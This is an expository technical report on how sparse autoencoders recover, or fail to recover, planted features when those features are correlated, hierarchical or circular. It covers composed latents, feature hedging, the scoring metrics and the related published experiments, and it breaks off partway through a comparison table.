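# How correlated and manifold-structured planted features mislead sparse dictionary learning

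## Planted features, sparse autoencoders and how recovery is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to break the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that people can interpret. It is a form of sparse dictionary learning, which describes each data point as a sum of a few entries from a long list of learned patterns. Nobody has the correct list for a language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's output against it. They therefore also build artificial data from parts they chose themselves, called *planted features*, train an SAE on that data, and check whether it recovers them. SAEs recover planted features well when the features are simple and mostly unrelated, but recovery gets worse, in specific and repeatable ways, when the features tend to occur together, nest inside one another or take their values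 along a circle.

### Activations, directions and superposition

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. This list is called the *activation*, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Interpreting the numbers one at a time, each as the output of one neuron, works badly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

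Directions seem to be a better unit than neurons. On the *linear representation hypothesis*, each concept (or *feature*) has its own direction $d_i$, a vector of length one, and the activation is approximately a weighted sum:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input, and $b$ is a constant offset. The strengths are sparse, meaning that most are zero on any one input.

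A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. Networks appear to store more than $n$ features by letting their directions overlap a little, which is called *superposition*. This overlap causes interference. Suppose two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular) and the first feature is on at strength 5. A readout along the second direction then returns 1, although the second feature is absent.

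Sparsity makes this tolerable. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout that ends in a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) recovers both almost perfectly. Every purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

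### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, dictionary learning has to find the directions and identify which few are active on each input. Solving the second task exactly is NP-hard on its own. An SAE approximates both with little computation. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to stronger iterative methods partly because those methods might recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

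An SAE has one hidden layer. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, the encoder and decoder are

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\sigma$ is a ReLU or a variant of it. Each entry of $f$ is a *latent*. The encoder determines when latent $j$ fires and how strongly, and column $j$ of the decoder matrix, $w_j$, is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat a$. The full set of decoder directions is the *dictionary*, and its *width* is the number of latents. Two measures of sparsity come up constantly: L0 is the number of latents active on an input, and L1 is the sum of their activation values.

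Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda S(f) + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, with $\lambda$ controlling the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Some designs add the third term to stop latents from becoming permanently inactive.

The common variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

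- **L1** SAEs use the L1 sum as the penalty $S$. This has a known side effect. With decoder directions of length one, a latent that reconstructs a lone feature of strength $c$ minimises $(c-f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the minimum is at $f = c - \lambda/2$, so strengths come out too small.
- **TopK** SAEs keep the $k$ largest latent values on each input, set the rest to zero and need no penalty.
- **BatchTopK** SAEs make the same cut across a whole batch of inputs, which fixes the average L0 but leaves room for more latents on a complicated input than on a simple one.
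- **JumpReLU** SAEs have a learned threshold for each latent, below which it stays off, and penalise L0 directly.

None of these objectives includes the true features. Training only pushes towards accurate reconstruction with little activity, so an SAE will recover the planted features if they happen to describe the data accurately with the least activity. Much of what goes wrong with correlated features happens because other features can describe the data accurately with less activity.

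### How to plant a feature

Experimenters vary the details, but the recipe in *SynthSAEBench* is general enough to show how most planted data work.

1. Choose $N$ directions $d_i$ at random, each of length one, in a space of $D$ dimensions. Setting $N$ larger than $D$ creates superposition. An optional optimisation step pushes the directions apart so that fewer pairs overlap by accident.
2. Choose which features fire. Each feature gets a firing probability $p_i$. For every sample, draw a vector $g$ from a multivariate normal distribution with correlation matrix $\Sigma$, and switch feature $i$ on if $g_i$ exceeds the threshold $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The threshold guarantees the right firing rate and $\Sigma$ controls which features fire together. With $p = 0.1$ for two features the threshold is about 1.28. If their entries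 in $g$ are independent, they fire together on 1% of samples; if the entries are identical, on 10%.
3. Choose the strengths. A feature that is on gets $c_i = \text{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i)$, with $\epsilon_i$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. To plant a hierarchy, set the strength of a "child" feature to zero whenever its "parent" is off.
4. Add everything up: $a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$.
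5. Train an SAE on many such activations without giving it the directions or the strengths, and then compare its latents with the planted features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this a lower-bound test. The data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction, the setting SAEs were designed for, so an architecture that fails here is unlikely to work on a real language model. That seems right, but passing the test shows little about language models, whose features may be messier. A particular failure also carries over only if the planted statistics resemble the real ones, which is hard to check because, as Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the true features of a language model are unknown.

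### Scoring the match

A sparse autoencoder has to recover both a feature's direction and when the feature fires, and each has its own score.

For directions, the usual score is the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). Despite the name it is an average of cosine similarities. One computes $|w_j \cdot d_i|$ for every latent and every planted feature, uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and averages over the matched pairs. With $L$ latents and $N$ planted features,

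$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\text{matched}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

The one-to-one condition can halve the score. Take two perpendicular planted features, A and B, and a dictionary of two latents, one pointing halfway between A and B and the other perpendicular to both. If both features can be matched to the same latent, each is matched to the halfway one at a cosine of 0.71, so the average is 0.71. Under one-to-one matching, one feature has to be matched to the other latent, at a cosine of 0, and the average drops to 0.35.

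*F1* measures how well a latent's firing detects a planted feature. Precision ($P$) is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall ($R$) is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires, and F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$. *SynthSAEBench* compares each latent with the planted feature closest to it in direction, so here two latents may share a feature. It then averages F1 over latents.

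Cosine similarity and F1 can disagree. Suppose a third of all squares are blue, and a latent's decoder direction exactly matches the planted direction for "square", but the latent fires on every square except the blue ones. Its cosine similarity is 1, but its F1 is 0.8 because its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3. To check both scores, Chanin built a "perfect oracle" whose decoder holds planted directions and whose encoder returns the exact planted strengths. It scores 1.0 on both.

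### The 2022 baseline

Early results were encouraging. In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report on work at the AI company Conjecture. They trained an L1 SAE on planted data and were slightly surprised to find that it both reconstructed the data and recovered the planted directions.

The features in this setup fired in a correlated way, although later accounts sometimes treat them as independent. To get the correlations, the team drew a vector from a multivariate normal distribution with a random covariance matrix and converted each entry to a number between 0 and 1 with the normal cumulative distribution function. They then scaled these numbers to the desired firing rates, which decayed exponentially along the list of features, and used them as the probabilities of separate coin flips that decided which features fired. The feature directions were uniformly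 random, with twice as many features as dimensions, and active features had uniformly distributed strengths.

Those coin flips keep the correlations weak and diffuse. The converted numbers average one half, so the average product of two of them is one quarter if they are independent and can never exceed one half. If the scaling steps only multiply each probability by a roughly constant factor, two features fire together at most twice as often as they would by chance. Two features that are each active 5% of the time would fire together in at most 0.5% of samples, compared with 5% if they always fired together, so no feature reliably accompanied another.

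On these data, recovery was good over a "Goldilocks zone" of L1 penalties nearly an order of magnitude wide, roughly 0.03 to 0.3 when the dictionary had as many latents as planted features. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as planted features still recovered those features almost completely, though larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. Conjecture also reported that when the penalty was too small, the SAE reconstructed the data well but recovered the features poorly, so low reconstruction error did not guarantee good recovery.

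The team scored recovery by *mean max cosine similarity*, which averages each planted feature's similarity to its closest latent and ignores the leftover latents. High scores at eight times the necessary width therefore mean that every planted feature had a good latent somewhere in the dictionary, but they don't show what the other seven-eighths of the latents had learned. The language-model results were also less clear. In *Minor sparse coding update*, slides on their work of early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge recalled substantial differences between the toy data and the language model.

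### The claim that there is one right dictionary

Results like these encouraged the hope that, if a wide enough SAE recovers planted features, a wide enough SAE trained on a language model might recover the model's own. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) make this hope precise by defining a set of units as *canonical* if it is unique (no rival versions exist), complete (it includes every feature needed) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They trace the conjecture that SAEs might identify such "true features" to Bricken and colleagues, who wrote of a "basic set" of meaningful directions but said they were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description.

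The 2022 experiment mostly tested completeness. Its score ignored surplus latents, so it could not show whether any of them represented combinations of planted features. Its data also provided little incentive for an SAE to learn such combinations, because a latent reserved for a pair of features that almost never fire together would almost never be useful.

Which dictionary the sparsity incentive favours depends on the data. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes, where every object has one of each. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and shape, describes each object with two active latents. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one active latent per object. The second dictionary is sparser and every latent is interpretable, but none is atomic. A sufficiently wide SAE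 may therefore learn the combinations instead of the individual colours and shapes, even when the features have no unusual geometry.

The 2022 features were also all one-dimensional. Each was a direction with a strength, which is exactly the format of an SAE latent, but a language model's features may not all have that format.

### Why experimenters also plant circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give the best-known counterexample in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and looked at what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles, and in Mistral 7B they found circles for the days and months. A circle needs two coordinates, which can't be split into separate features. They call a feature *irreducible*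 if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together.

They also tested whether models use the circles, on which day number $\alpha$ sits at $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/7, \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", they replaced the model's position on the circle with that of a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

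*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the loops for days and months in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along the fitted curve took the model's output through the neighbouring days in order, while moving it in a straight line across the interior made probability jump between non-neighbouring days.

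The weekdays lie on a circle in Llama 3.1 8B, but they seem to function as seven separate states rather than a continuum. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) moved activations around this circle at an early layer and found that later layers responded in steps, changing little near each day and rapidly between days. Steering close to the output, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, gave a smoother response. Explicit clock times shifted a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts.

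This affects how well planted circles can stand in for the weekday circle. Seven latents, one per day, can describe seven states almost exactly, but they can only approximate a ring on which every angle occurs. Shi and colleagues add that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses correlated one-dimensional features into too few dimensions. If the weekday circle arose this way, it would be another case of features that occur together.

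## Features that occur in pairs and the composed latents they produce

Suppose two planted features have perpendicular unit directions and both fire at strength 1. Two latents, one per feature, reconstruct the activation with a value of 1 each, so their L1 is 2. The two directions sum to a vector of length $\sqrt 2$, so a single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a value of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the composed latent lowers the L1 by 29% and the L0 from 2 to 1, so any of the usual sparsity penalties is lower for it on this input.

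Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that this saving could make an SAE miss other features. In Till's example, features 1 and 2 are common and often fire together, feature 3 is rare, and the SAE has three latents. Ideally each latent would learn one feature, but the loss may be lower if the latents represent feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone, and the two together, leaving feature 3 out of the dictionary.

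Till gives no numbers, but if $\lambda = 0.1$ and every strength equals 1, the composed latent lowers the loss by about 0.059 each time the pair occurs. Omitting feature 3 raises the loss by about 0.9 each time that feature occurs, because it adds a squared error of 1 and removes the 0.1 penalty on the feature's latent. The swap therefore lowers the total loss if the pair is more than about fifteen times as common as feature 3.

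The swap also needs a suitable encoder. The latent for feature 1 has to stay off when feature 2 is present, so it needs a negative weight on feature 2. (A similar silence in hierarchies is called feature absorption.) A commenter on Till's post proposed weights that do this. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the strengths of the two features, and the pair latent has a bias of −1, the three latents compute

$$\text{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2), \qquad \text{ReLU}(a_2 - a_1), \qquad \text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)$$

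and exactly one of them fires on each of the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). This works only because the strengths are fixed. On (0.5, 0.5) none of the three fires, and on (2, 0) the pair latent fires although feature 2 is absent. Till expected variable strengths to make things worse: an SAE with spare latents might use them for several different ratios of features 1 and 2 before using one for feature 3.

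Till thought composed latents could also explain *feature splitting*, in which wider SAEs have several specific latents where a narrower one has a general latent. One of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs, with 512 latents, had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose. Another, with 16,384 latents, had one for "the" in texts on complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the wider SAEs might be approaching the model's true, very fine-grained features. On Till's account, the true features could be coarse (the word, the mathematical context, the topic), and a wider SAE has room for more of their combinations.

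As a remedy, Till proposed adding a penalty on the absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, because composed latents that share a part point in similar directions. A commenter tried a version of this penalty on an SAE with 8,192 latents, trained on a one-layer language model. It had little effect on reconstruction or sparsity, with the reconstruction score falling from 0.846 to 0.828 and L0 rising from about 17 to 18. But the model's true features were not known, so nobody could tell whether the latents had become more atomic.

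### Two sets of two features

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the argument on about the smallest planted dataset that allows it. The dataset has two sets of features, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{y_1, y_2\}$, like two colours and two shapes. Every input has exactly one feature from each set, and the four possible pairs are equally common. Feature strengths are uniform between 0 and 1. In one version of the data, which this report calls *equal-strength*, both features in a pair have the same strength. In the other, *independent-strength*, each feature's strength is drawn independently.

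The team did not choose the feature directions by hand. They trained a small network, a design from earlier work at the AI company Anthropic, to compress the four inputs into two hidden dimensions and then restore them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and the SAE is trained on $h$. The network placed $x_1$ and $x_2$ at opposite ends of one line, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ at opposite ends of a perpendicular line. This *antipodal* storage works because two features of the same set never fire together. The result still surprised the team, because each feature is active in half of all inputs and networks usually store unrelated features in superposition only when they are rarely active.

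The SAE's loss was the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared length of $h$, plus $\lambda$ times the L1 penalty. On the equal-strength data, the team trained five SAEs with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.3$. All five learned composed latents, and only one learned any planted feature. The team also tried five learning rates and five values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1, but no setting reliably prevented composed latents.

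On the independent-strength data, the SAEs learned composed latents even more cleanly at almost every setting. A few runs with a high learning rate and a small penalty found individual features. But other runs at the same settings reached a lower loss with composed latents, so picking the run with the lowest loss would have given the wrong dictionary.

Anders and colleagues then tried Till's remedy in two forms. Penalising the average cosine similarity changed nothing, because the four composed directions are at right angles or opposite to one another, just like the four planted directions, and rotating the whole set doesn't change a penalty on the angles between latents. Penalising the average *absolute* similarity gave either the same solution or a worse one, in which two latents collapsed onto the same direction. The team found that collapsed latents stay where they are because the penalty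 rises on the way to the unused direction. If a latent shares its direction with one other latent and is perpendicular to the remaining two, its absolute similarities add up to 1. To reach the unused direction, it has to pass through a position at 45, 45 and 135 degrees to the others, where the sum is 2.12.

Finally, they let some inputs contain only one feature. They tried this for 50% and 75% of inputs and published the results for 75%, where each feature appears alone on 18.75% of inputs and each pair appears on 6.25%. More SAEs then recovered the planted features, including some with the lowest loss. Many still did not, even with independent strengths, and neither the learning rate nor the penalty showed a consistent effect.

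### When the composed dictionary has the lower L1

Some arithmetic that the post does not include suggests that the 75% result is not strong evidence for Till's argument, even though the true features appear alone most of the time and the SAE still combines them.

If the planted directions are unit vectors along the two axes of the hidden plane, every input is a point $(\pm a, \pm b)$, with $b = 0$ or $a = 0$ when a feature appears alone. Two possible dictionaries of four latents both reconstruct every point exactly. The *axis-aligned* dictionary has one latent per planted feature, and its L1 is $a + b$. The *diagonal* dictionary is the axis-aligned one rotated by 45 degrees, with one latent per pair. If $a \ge b$, two of its latents have the values $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, which sum to $\sqrt2\,a$. In general, its L1 is $\sqrt2\,\max(a,b)$.

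For independent strengths, the larger of two uniform numbers averages 2/3, which gives these average costs:

| Strengths | Input | L1, axis-aligned | L1, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equal to 1 | pair | 2 | 1.41 |
| Equal to 1 | single feature | 1 | 1.41 |
| Independent, uniform on 0 to 1 | pair | 1 | 0.94 |
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | single feature | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Let $p$ be the share of inputs with a single feature. With fixed strengths, the average L1 is $2 - p$ for the axis-aligned dictionary and $\sqrt2$ for the diagonal one, so the axis-aligned dictionary has the lower L1 once $p$ exceeds $2 - \sqrt2$, or about 59%. The threshold is the same for the equal-strength data, since scaling a whole input scales both L1 norms by the same factor. With independent strengths, the averages are $1 - 0.5p$ and $0.943 - 0.236p$, and the threshold falls to about 22%.

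At 75%, the L1 penalty is lower for the planted features in both versions of the data. With independent strengths, it is 0.625 for the axis-aligned dictionary and 0.766 for the diagonal one, so the planted features have an 18% lower penalty. The sparsity incentive alone therefore cannot explain why some SAEs learned composed latents at 75%.

Spare latents don't explain the composites either. Anders and colleagues' account of the angles between decoder directions implies that their SAEs had only four latents, so a run that learned composites learned them in place of planted features. The calculation assumes exact reconstruction, which is a poor approximation at the largest penalties they used. At $\lambda = 1$, reconstructing a lone feature of strength 1 at half strength minimizes the loss. But the failures also occurred at smaller penalties.

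Training more likely got stuck. In the comments on the post, Till pointed out that many of the runs on equal-strength data had not reached the best solution for their own objective, which would have put all four latents exactly on the diagonals. Till suspected that the very small number of parameters caused local minima. Anders reported preliminary results in which larger dictionaries got stuck less often.

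The geometry gives this some support, at least for equal strengths. If the diagonal cross rotates rigidly towards the axes, its L1 at an angle $\theta$ from them is $(2-p)\cos\theta + p\sin\theta$. At $p = 0.75$, this is 1.41 on the diagonals, rises to 1.46 at about 31 degrees, then falls to 1.25 on the axes. An SAE that settles on the diagonals early in training would have to increase its L1 before it could reach the axes by this rotation.

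When the strengths are independent, there is no such barrier, because turning the diagonal cross in either direction immediately lowers its L1, although very slowly at first. If the published runs at 75% were stuck, it was probably in a less regular arrangement, such as one where two latents share a direction.

When every input is a pair, the diagonal dictionary lowers the L1 total by 29% on the equal-strength data but only 6% on the independent-strength data. The composed latents still came out more cleanly on the independent-strength data, which also suggests that the L1 total was not the only factor.

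### Were the pairs the real features?

One reader also raised a more basic objection in the comments on the post. The reader argued that the SAE receives only points in a plane, not the directions the experimenters had in mind, and that infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes can describe a plane. The reader considered the SAEs successful because they had found four directions that together describe all the data.

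The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan thought the problem was worse than that. In the equal-strength data, $x_1 - x_2$ and $y_1 - y_2$ always have the same absolute value, so every point lies on one of two diagonal lines that meet only at the origin. The diagonals describe the data with one active latent per input, so by the usual standards of sparse coding they are the real structure. Chan compared the L1 penalties for a pair of strength $A$, which are $2A$ with the original features and $\sqrt2 A$ with the diagonals, ignoring the size of the weights. Chan added that such reasoning is why people expect an L1 penalty to find true features.

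Anders agreed, replying that the "true actual features" in the equal-strength data were not the intended ones, so the SAE was not really learning composed features. Anders regretted not going straight to the independent-strength data, and after another month of work no longer thought that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the question.

Chan extended the objection to the independent-strength data, where points with all combinations of signs fill a square, and wrote that the principal directions of a square are its diagonals. Anders accepted this too, but it isn't quite right. Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance, and both datasets have the same variance in every direction of the plane. The diagonals stand out because the L1 penalty is lowest there.

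In the independent-strength data, the planted axes are statistically independent, so knowing a point's position along one doesn't help predict its position along the other. The diagonals are not independent, because a point at the far end of one must be at zero on the other. A method that searched for independent coordinates would therefore find the planted features, while one that minimises L1 finds the diagonals. So the SAEs seem to have got the independent-strength data wrong, while for the equal-strength data the experimenters seem to have labelled the wrong features as correct.

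The objection is weakest where single features are common, because many points then lie exactly on the planted axes. The original L1 argument holds in a range between the two cases. With fixed strengths, the composed dictionary still has a lower L1 penalty when up to 59% of inputs show a feature alone. Anders and colleagues ran SAEs at 50%, inside that range, but didn't publish the plots.

Anders also resisted the idea that a rotated dictionary is as good as the original. In this plane, one can recover $x_1$ by adding two composed latents. But an SAE for a language model might have separate latents for "the" in contexts A, B and C, and Anders saw no clear way to recover the model's feature for "the", if it has one, from these.

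### Larger sets of features

A dictionary of composites usually needs more latents than a dictionary of parts, because $m$ colours and $n$ shapes give $m + n$ parts but $m \times n$ composites. With two sets of two, there are four of each. Leask and colleagues' example has six parts and nine composites, and a hundred colours and a hundred shapes would give 200 parts and 10,000 composites. Each composite would then fire on only one input in ten thousand, while each part would fire on one in a hundred.

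Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the planted features once the sets are large enough. This is plausible because an SAE narrower than $m \times n$ cannot have a latent for every pair, and the training data contains few examples from which to learn a latent for a rare pair.

However, the reduction in L1 on each input doesn't depend on the number of colours and shapes. If strengths are fixed and every input is a pair, the L1 is 1.41 with a composed latent and 2 with the two separate parts. With a hundred colours, a hundred shapes and 10,000 latents, the dictionary of composites would still have the lowest L1. With 1,000 latents, an SAE could keep all 200 parts and use the other 800 for composites, which would lower the L1 on 8% of inputs. The best dictionary therefore probably changes gradually as width increases, from parts to a mixture to composites.

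Adding a third set of features increases both the sparsity advantage of composite latents and the number of extra latents they require. Three features firing together incur a sparsity penalty of 3 as separate latents and 1.73 as one composite, but representing every combination of five colours, three shapes and four sizes takes 60 composites, compared with 12 separate latents.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give an intuitive reason why composites stop being efficient. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", which is efficient until a tree appears alone. Describing that tree takes "sidewalktree" plus a second new word, "nosidewalk". This vocabulary is as large as "tree" and "sidewalk", and the description is longer. The diagonal dictionary has the same weakness because a lone $x_1$ requires two active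 latents, the one for $x_1$ with $y_1$ and the one for $x_1$ with $y_2$, whose $y$ components cancel.

They also prove a version of this. Suppose $M$ features generate the data, at most $K$ are active on any input, and their directions are distinct enough that sparse combinations cannot be confused. Suppose also that the data are *rich*, meaning that every set of $K$ features occurs together, with strengths so varied that the inputs do not fit into finitely many spaces of lower dimension. Then a dictionary that describes every input exactly needs at least $K$ active latents on some input, and at least $2K$ if it has fewer than $M$ latents.

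The richness condition rules out composite latents. A single latent can replace a pair of features only if their strengths keep a fixed ratio, because all inputs with that pair then lie on a line. If the strengths vary independently, the inputs fill a plane, which one latent cannot represent.

The theorem does not cover the experiment by Anders and colleagues, even when the strengths are independent. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ never occur together, so the data are not rich, and their opposite directions cancel, which violates the condition on directions. Data on colours and shapes would usually not be rich either, since an object rarely has two colours at once. So the theorem does not settle what happens when mutually exclusive sets grow.

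Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies $m$, $n$ and the SAE's width and records when the SAE learns individual features instead of composites. Anders and colleagues listed this as future work. When a commenter cited Conjecture's 2022 results as evidence that the problem disappears with many features, Anders asked whether a few very strongly correlated features could bring it back even in a large model.

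### Compositions in a latent's value

In all of these examples, a latent's firing shows which features are present, but its value can also carry information about a composition. For instance, when $x_1$ and $y_1$ fire with strengths $a > b$ in the diagonal dictionary, one of the two active latents has the value $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, which measures how much stronger $x_1$ is than $y_1$.

Something similar can happen in networks that learn their own representation. *Order by Scale* (2025) finds that a small attention-only transformer that has to track the order of its inputs does so by relative magnitude. The transformer sums the input vectors with different weights. With made-up numbers, "A then B" could be $0.7A + 0.3B$ and "B then A" could be $0.3A + 0.7B$. Both sums contain the same two features, so a list of the active features does not reveal the order.

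*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) examines what SAEs learn from a model trained to copy ordered pairs of symbols. In one SAE, the value of one latent had a correlation of 0.807 with the model's attention to the first symbol minus its attention to the second. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Scaling the highly correlated latent up or down made the model swap the order of its output in 49.8% of all cases, and in 77.8% of the cases where the latent was active.

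This result comes from one latent in one SAE on a very simple task, and the latent did not control the order everywhere. But the intervention shows that the latent's value affects the output. This effect would not have appeared in an analysis that records only whether latents are on or off, such as scoring by F1.

An SAE can also fail to isolate a combination that the network does use. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) studies a two-layer transformer that answers questions about facts such as "Alice lives in Paris". For each fact, the first layer writes an "address" that combines the entity with the relation, and the second layer uses this address to look up the answer. A linear readout identifies the address with 100% accuracy, and changing the address redirects the model to a wrong fact. The address is nearly the sum of an entity part and a relation part, which together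 explain 99.8% of its variance. SAEs trained on these activations reconstructed them well enough to preserve the model's full accuracy, but did not produce a clean individual latent for each address.

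## Correlated features merged by a dictionary with too little capacity

Correlated features can mislead an SAE through its sparsity penalty, which composed latents lower. They can also mislead it through its squared reconstruction error if the SAE has fewer latents than the data has features. A latent that should track one feature then also contains part of a correlated one. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect *feature hedging*. They expect it in nearly every SAE trained on a language model, because such SAEs almost certainly have too few latents and almost every feature is somewhat correlated with others. Shi and colleagues list the paper as a preprint without peer review, but a short calculation reproduces its central result.

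### One latent for two features

The smallest experiment has two planted features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, with perpendicular unit directions in a 50-dimensional space. Each has strength 1 whenever it fires. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single latent on sums of the two. They kept $f_1$ firing on 25% of inputs and varied how often $f_2$ fired with and without it. They hoped the latent would point along $f_1$, the more common feature, and ignore $f_2$.

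They got this result when the features were independent and $f_2$ fired on 20% of inputs. But $f_2$ also appeared in the decoder bias, with a length of 0.2, equal to its firing rate. The bias adds the same vector to every reconstruction, so it acts like a latent that is always on. An amount $b$ of $f_2$ in the bias adds an error of $b^2$ on the 80% of inputs without $f_2$, and reduces the error from 1 to $(1-b)^2$ on the other 20%. The average error is lowest at $b = 0.2$, where it is 0.16, compared with 0.20 when the bias contains no $f_2$.

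Next, they made $f_2$ a child of $f_1$. $f_2$ fired on 20% of the inputs that contained $f_1$ and never without it, so both features were present on 5% of all inputs. The latent was now a mixture of the two, and its cosine similarity with $f_2$ was about a quarter of its similarity with $f_1$ in both the encoder and the decoder.

The latent still contained some $f_2$ without a strict hierarchy, when $f_2$ fired on 20% of inputs with $f_1$ and 10% of inputs without it. According to an earlier post on the same work, also called *Feature Hedging*, the amount was only slightly smaller than in the hierarchy. Swapping the two rates, so that $f_2$ was more likely to fire without $f_1$, made the latent contain a *negative* amount of $f_2$.

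A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing only for the positively correlated pair, where it was plain at a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and gone at 0.1. If the encoder has a positive component of $f_2$, the latent also activates when $f_2$ fires alone, and a large enough penalty on this extra activation removes the mixing. The mixing remained in the hierarchy and with a negative component because neither causes extra activation. In the hierarchy, $f_2$ never fires alone, and a negative component can only reduce the latent's activation.

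With a second latent, the SAE recovered the positively correlated pair and the anti-correlated pair perfectly, even though the penalty coefficient for the positive pair was still 0.001. The correlation had not changed, so the earlier mixing must have come from the shortage of latents. For the parent and child features, a second latent instead leads to feature absorption, in which the parent's latent stops firing when the child is present.

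### Why squared error favours a mixture

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated the incentive by plotting the loss for different mixtures. The derivation below, which is not in their paper, leads to the same minimum and gives the expected size of the effect.

Take a single latent with direction $\ell$, a vector of length one. Suppose that its encoder and decoder are the same (a *tied* SAE), that there are no biases, and that it fires on every non-zero input. It then reconstructs the activation $a$ as $(\ell \cdot a)\,\ell$, and the squared error is $\|a\|^2 - (\ell\cdot a)^2$. The average over the data is

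$$\mathbb{E}\|a\|^2 - \ell^\top M \ell, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top]$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\ell$, so the best direction is the one that maximises $\ell^\top M \ell$. That is the top eigenvector of $M$, the second-moment matrix of the data. For a parent that fires alone with probability $p$ and with its child with probability $q$, the matrix in the coordinates $(f_1, f_2)$ is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} p+q & q \\ q & q \end{pmatrix}$$

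Writing the eigenvector as $f_1 + r f_2$ gives the condition $q r^2 + p r - q = 0$, and so

$$r = \frac{-p + \sqrt{p^2 + 4q^2}}{2q}$$

The mixing ratio $r$ is zero only if $q$ is zero, meaning the child never fires. If the child is rare, $r$ is close to $q/p$. The *Feature Hedging* post contains an equivalent quadratic, written in terms of the parent's weight.

In the experiment, the parent fired on 25% of inputs and both features fired together on 5%, so $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.05$. This gives $r = 0.24$, close to the measured value of a quarter. Chanin and colleagues also plotted the loss for $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$, where the formula gives 0.30, and for $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.3$, where it gives 0.85. In both plots the minimum was at a mixture, and an L1 coefficient of 0.1 did not change it.

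With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.05$, a latent that points exactly along the parent has no squared error on the 20% of inputs with the parent alone and a squared error of 1 on the 5% with both parent and child, for an average of 0.05 over all inputs. The mixture has a squared error of 0.05 when the parent is alone and 0.55 when the child is also present, which averages 0.038. Squaring penalizes one large miss more than several small ones, so the SAE gets a lower average error by being slightly wrong on most inputs that contain the parent.

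This calculation omits the bias that the trained SAE had. If the latent responds linearly to all inputs and the bias can take any value, the bias accounts for the average activation, and the best direction becomes the top eigenvector of the *covariance* matrix. The table compares both calculations with the experiments. The two columns of ratios are again arithmetic that the paper does not include.

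| Planted pair | Ratio without a bias | Ratio with a bias | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.62 | 0 | No mixing |
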